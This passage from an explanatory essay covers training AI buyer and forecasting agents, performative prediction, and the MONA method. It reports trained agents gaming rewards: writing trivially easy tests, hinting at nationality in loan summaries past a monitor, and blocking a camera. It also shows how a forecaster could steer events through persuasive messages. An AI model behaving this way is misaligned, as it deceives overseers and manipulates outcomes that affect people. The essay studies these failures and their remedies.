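All four continuations share the same past and face the same future shoppers and truck delays. Suppose luck gives quarterly profit a standard deviation of $3,000, and a better order adds $700. The difference between two unrelated quarters has a standard deviation of about $4,240, so it would take about 147 pairs for the average gain to reach two standard errors. If the shared future gives the two profits a correlation of 0.95, the standard deviation of their difference falls to about $950, and eight pairs are enough.

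Luck can still affect which continuation wins. If demand for tomatoes happens to surge, the continuation that ordered too many will win, just as a 90% forecast scores better than a well-calibrated 70% forecast when the event happens. A simulator can average out this luck by replaying the morning with different random events.

A real company can't return to an earlier day and try a different decision, and its records may not show what its decisions achieved. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) gives the example of a company that restocks early because of a forecast shortage. Sales stay flat, as they would have if demand had been stable all along, and a model retrained on those records may treat the extra order as unnecessary. Xie and colleagues want companies to record the forecast, the model version, the buying rule and the order along with the result. These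 records would show where someone intervened, but not what would have happened otherwise. To estimate that, a company has to vary its decisions, as the Gemini agent did with its customers, or rely on assumptions about how the business works.

### Steadier behaviour, uncertain profit

The training was short, with four updates of 16 continuations each. Before and after it, Bansal and colleagues tested the model on a business they had not used for training, with the same instructions and 12 quarters each time.

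| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Times per quarter that it withdrew customer protection | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with losses above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

The trained model was more consistent than the untrained one, but it recognised hidden demand about as often. Much of the improvement in consistency may come from the untrained model's worst quarter, when it switched cover off 31 times in two days after misreading a single order. If each of these counted as a reversal, they make up nearly half of the untrained model's roughly 70 reversals.

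The profit gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,700. The two models' results were also too close to tell apart on the business used to choose between versions, and Bansal and colleagues' preset selection rule favoured the untrained model.

The trained model also relied too heavily on emergency purchases to protect customers. It spent $11,868 per quarter on them, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, and could have used a regular wholesale offer for about 90% of that spending. Bansal and colleagues suspect that an instruction that kept stocks low was the cause. Training may also have failed to correct the habit because every practice run began on day 60 or later, so the model never practised building up stock early in a quarter.

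### Forecasts that influence events

Forecasts can also change events if people act on them, and researchers call such forecasts *performative*. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy it described. For example, when a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers go there and make the forecast wrong. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast matches the outcome it produces.

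But a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees that an agent will choose that forecast, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. In their example, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a bank run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is q, the chance of a run becomes

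q − 1.5 × (q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | **0.054** |

Each of the first three forecasts matches the probability of a run that it produces. The 100% forecast overstates the danger, but it gets the best score because it makes a run almost certain. An ordinary forecaster can lower its expected Brier score only by reducing its own error. A forecaster that influences the event can also make it more predictable, which reduces the part of the expected score that is due to chance. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, in contrast to *learning*.

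Calibration doesn't show whether a forecaster is influencing the outcomes it predicts. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts can shape events and pass strict calibration tests without being desirable. For example, if a newspaper gave many banks a 90% chance of a run, and publishing those forecasts caused runs at nine in ten of them, the newspaper would be perfectly calibrated.

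*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, defines the two kinds of solution. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data its own use produces, and *performatively optimal* if no other model would score better when each is scored on the data its own use produces. In the example, 90% is stable and 100% is optimal. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that training can settle on honest forecasts if each update treats the chance of the event as fixed. The risk comes from training that also rewards the forecaster for changing that chance.

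### When influence earns a reward

An agent can be rewarded for influencing an outcome in live training, but not when it trains on past events, whose outcomes are already fixed. The agents that Han and colleagues trained in FutureWorld only search, read and forecast, so they have little opportunity to influence outcomes. But suppose an agent can also send messages, and is asked whether a company will recall a product. The chance is initially 30%. Three rollouts in a group forecast 30%, and a fourth forecasts 90%. The fourth may also have sent a persuasive message to a regulator, raising the chance to 80%.

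| Advantage | Recall | No recall | Average without the message | Average with the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 90% | +0.36 | −0.54 | −0.27 | **+0.18** |
| Each forecast of 30% | −0.12 | +0.18 | +0.09 | −0.06 |

The bold forecast loses on average unless the agent sends the message. When the agent does send it, the forecast beats the group, and the update makes both the message and the forecast more likely. If the agent had sent the message but still forecast 30%, it would have gained no advantage, because all four rollouts share one world and one outcome. The agent is rewarded for making an event more likely and also forecasting it boldly. It could also gain by stopping the recall and forecasting close to zero.

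A developer can also create this incentive without meaning to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a task in which a deliberately wrong prediction makes later predictions easier. Models did not learn this trick under ordinary training, but they often did when an outer program repeatedly copied the best performers. A developer who trains forecasters only on past events, then keeps whichever scores best over months of public use, would be selecting in a similar way.

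One remedy is to reward only forecasts that nobody sees. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes hiding a small random share of answers from people, scoring those automatically, and giving no reward for the rest. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this works because the reward no longer depends on what happens when people read the answer. The drawbacks are that few answers provide training data, and that the forecasts describe what would happen if nobody read them. Hiding forecasts also wouldn't stop the agent in the recall example from influencing the event, because it does so through its message rather than its forecast.

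Another remedy is to forecast the outcome separately for each possible response, such as infections with and without social distancing. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that correct forecasts then exist, provided the forecast affects the outcome only through that response. Ordinary scoring rules can still reward a forecaster for misleading people into choosing the response whose result is easiest to predict, so the paper also introduces new ones.

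### MONA: rewarding only what an overseer approves

These remedies don't suit a buyer, whose job is to influence what happens. Rewarding a buyer for distant results can select plans that nobody overseeing it understands. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) consider plans whose steps look harmless individually but together earn a reward in a way the developer didn't want. Developers can patch the reward to prevent such a plan only if someone notices the problem.

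Their proposal, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes which rewards reach each action:

ordinary training: reward now + all later rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance. This is a form of process supervision, with the added rule that later results must not affect the reward for earlier actions. In the recall example, the Brier reward would train only the forecast, and the overseer's approval would train the message.

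Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, compared the two methods on three tasks, giving both the same rewards:

- An agent wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write trivially easy tests. It scored higher than the MONA agent on its own tests but lower on hidden ones.
- An agent summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary. In the invented data, nationality gave away the right answer. With ordinary training, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and a monitor missed it. With MONA it didn't.
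- An agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training it learned to block the camera and push in two.

The results depended on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the approval was based on the result. The agent learned to pass hints to the frozen copy, and the cheating returned.

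MONA can also make an agent perform worse. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which baffled experts but proved brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for future, more capable agents, in cases where outcomes are an unreliable measure and people can't count on detecting a harmful plan. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, so it wouldn't stop the newspaper's AI, whose one published forecast both causes the bank run and earns the score.

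Good approval may also be hard to produce. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the camera task. In the original data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs, while MONA led to no cheating and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath replaced the exact approval with a trained classifier, and the best version still didn't cheat but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were very short, and an agent that can barely do the task may also be unable to cheat at it.

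A wholesale buyer trained with MONA would depend heavily on its overseer's foresight. The overseer will approve expensive cover on day 5 if they know that short deliveries drive restaurants away, but not if they notice only the price. The agent won't learn from that mistake even when it loses customers as a result, because those losses never count against the decision. Bansal and colleagues met a similar problem when they rewarded individual onion orders using a formula based only on onions. The scores for single orders rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell because onions share delivery charges, storage and cash with everything else the business buys.
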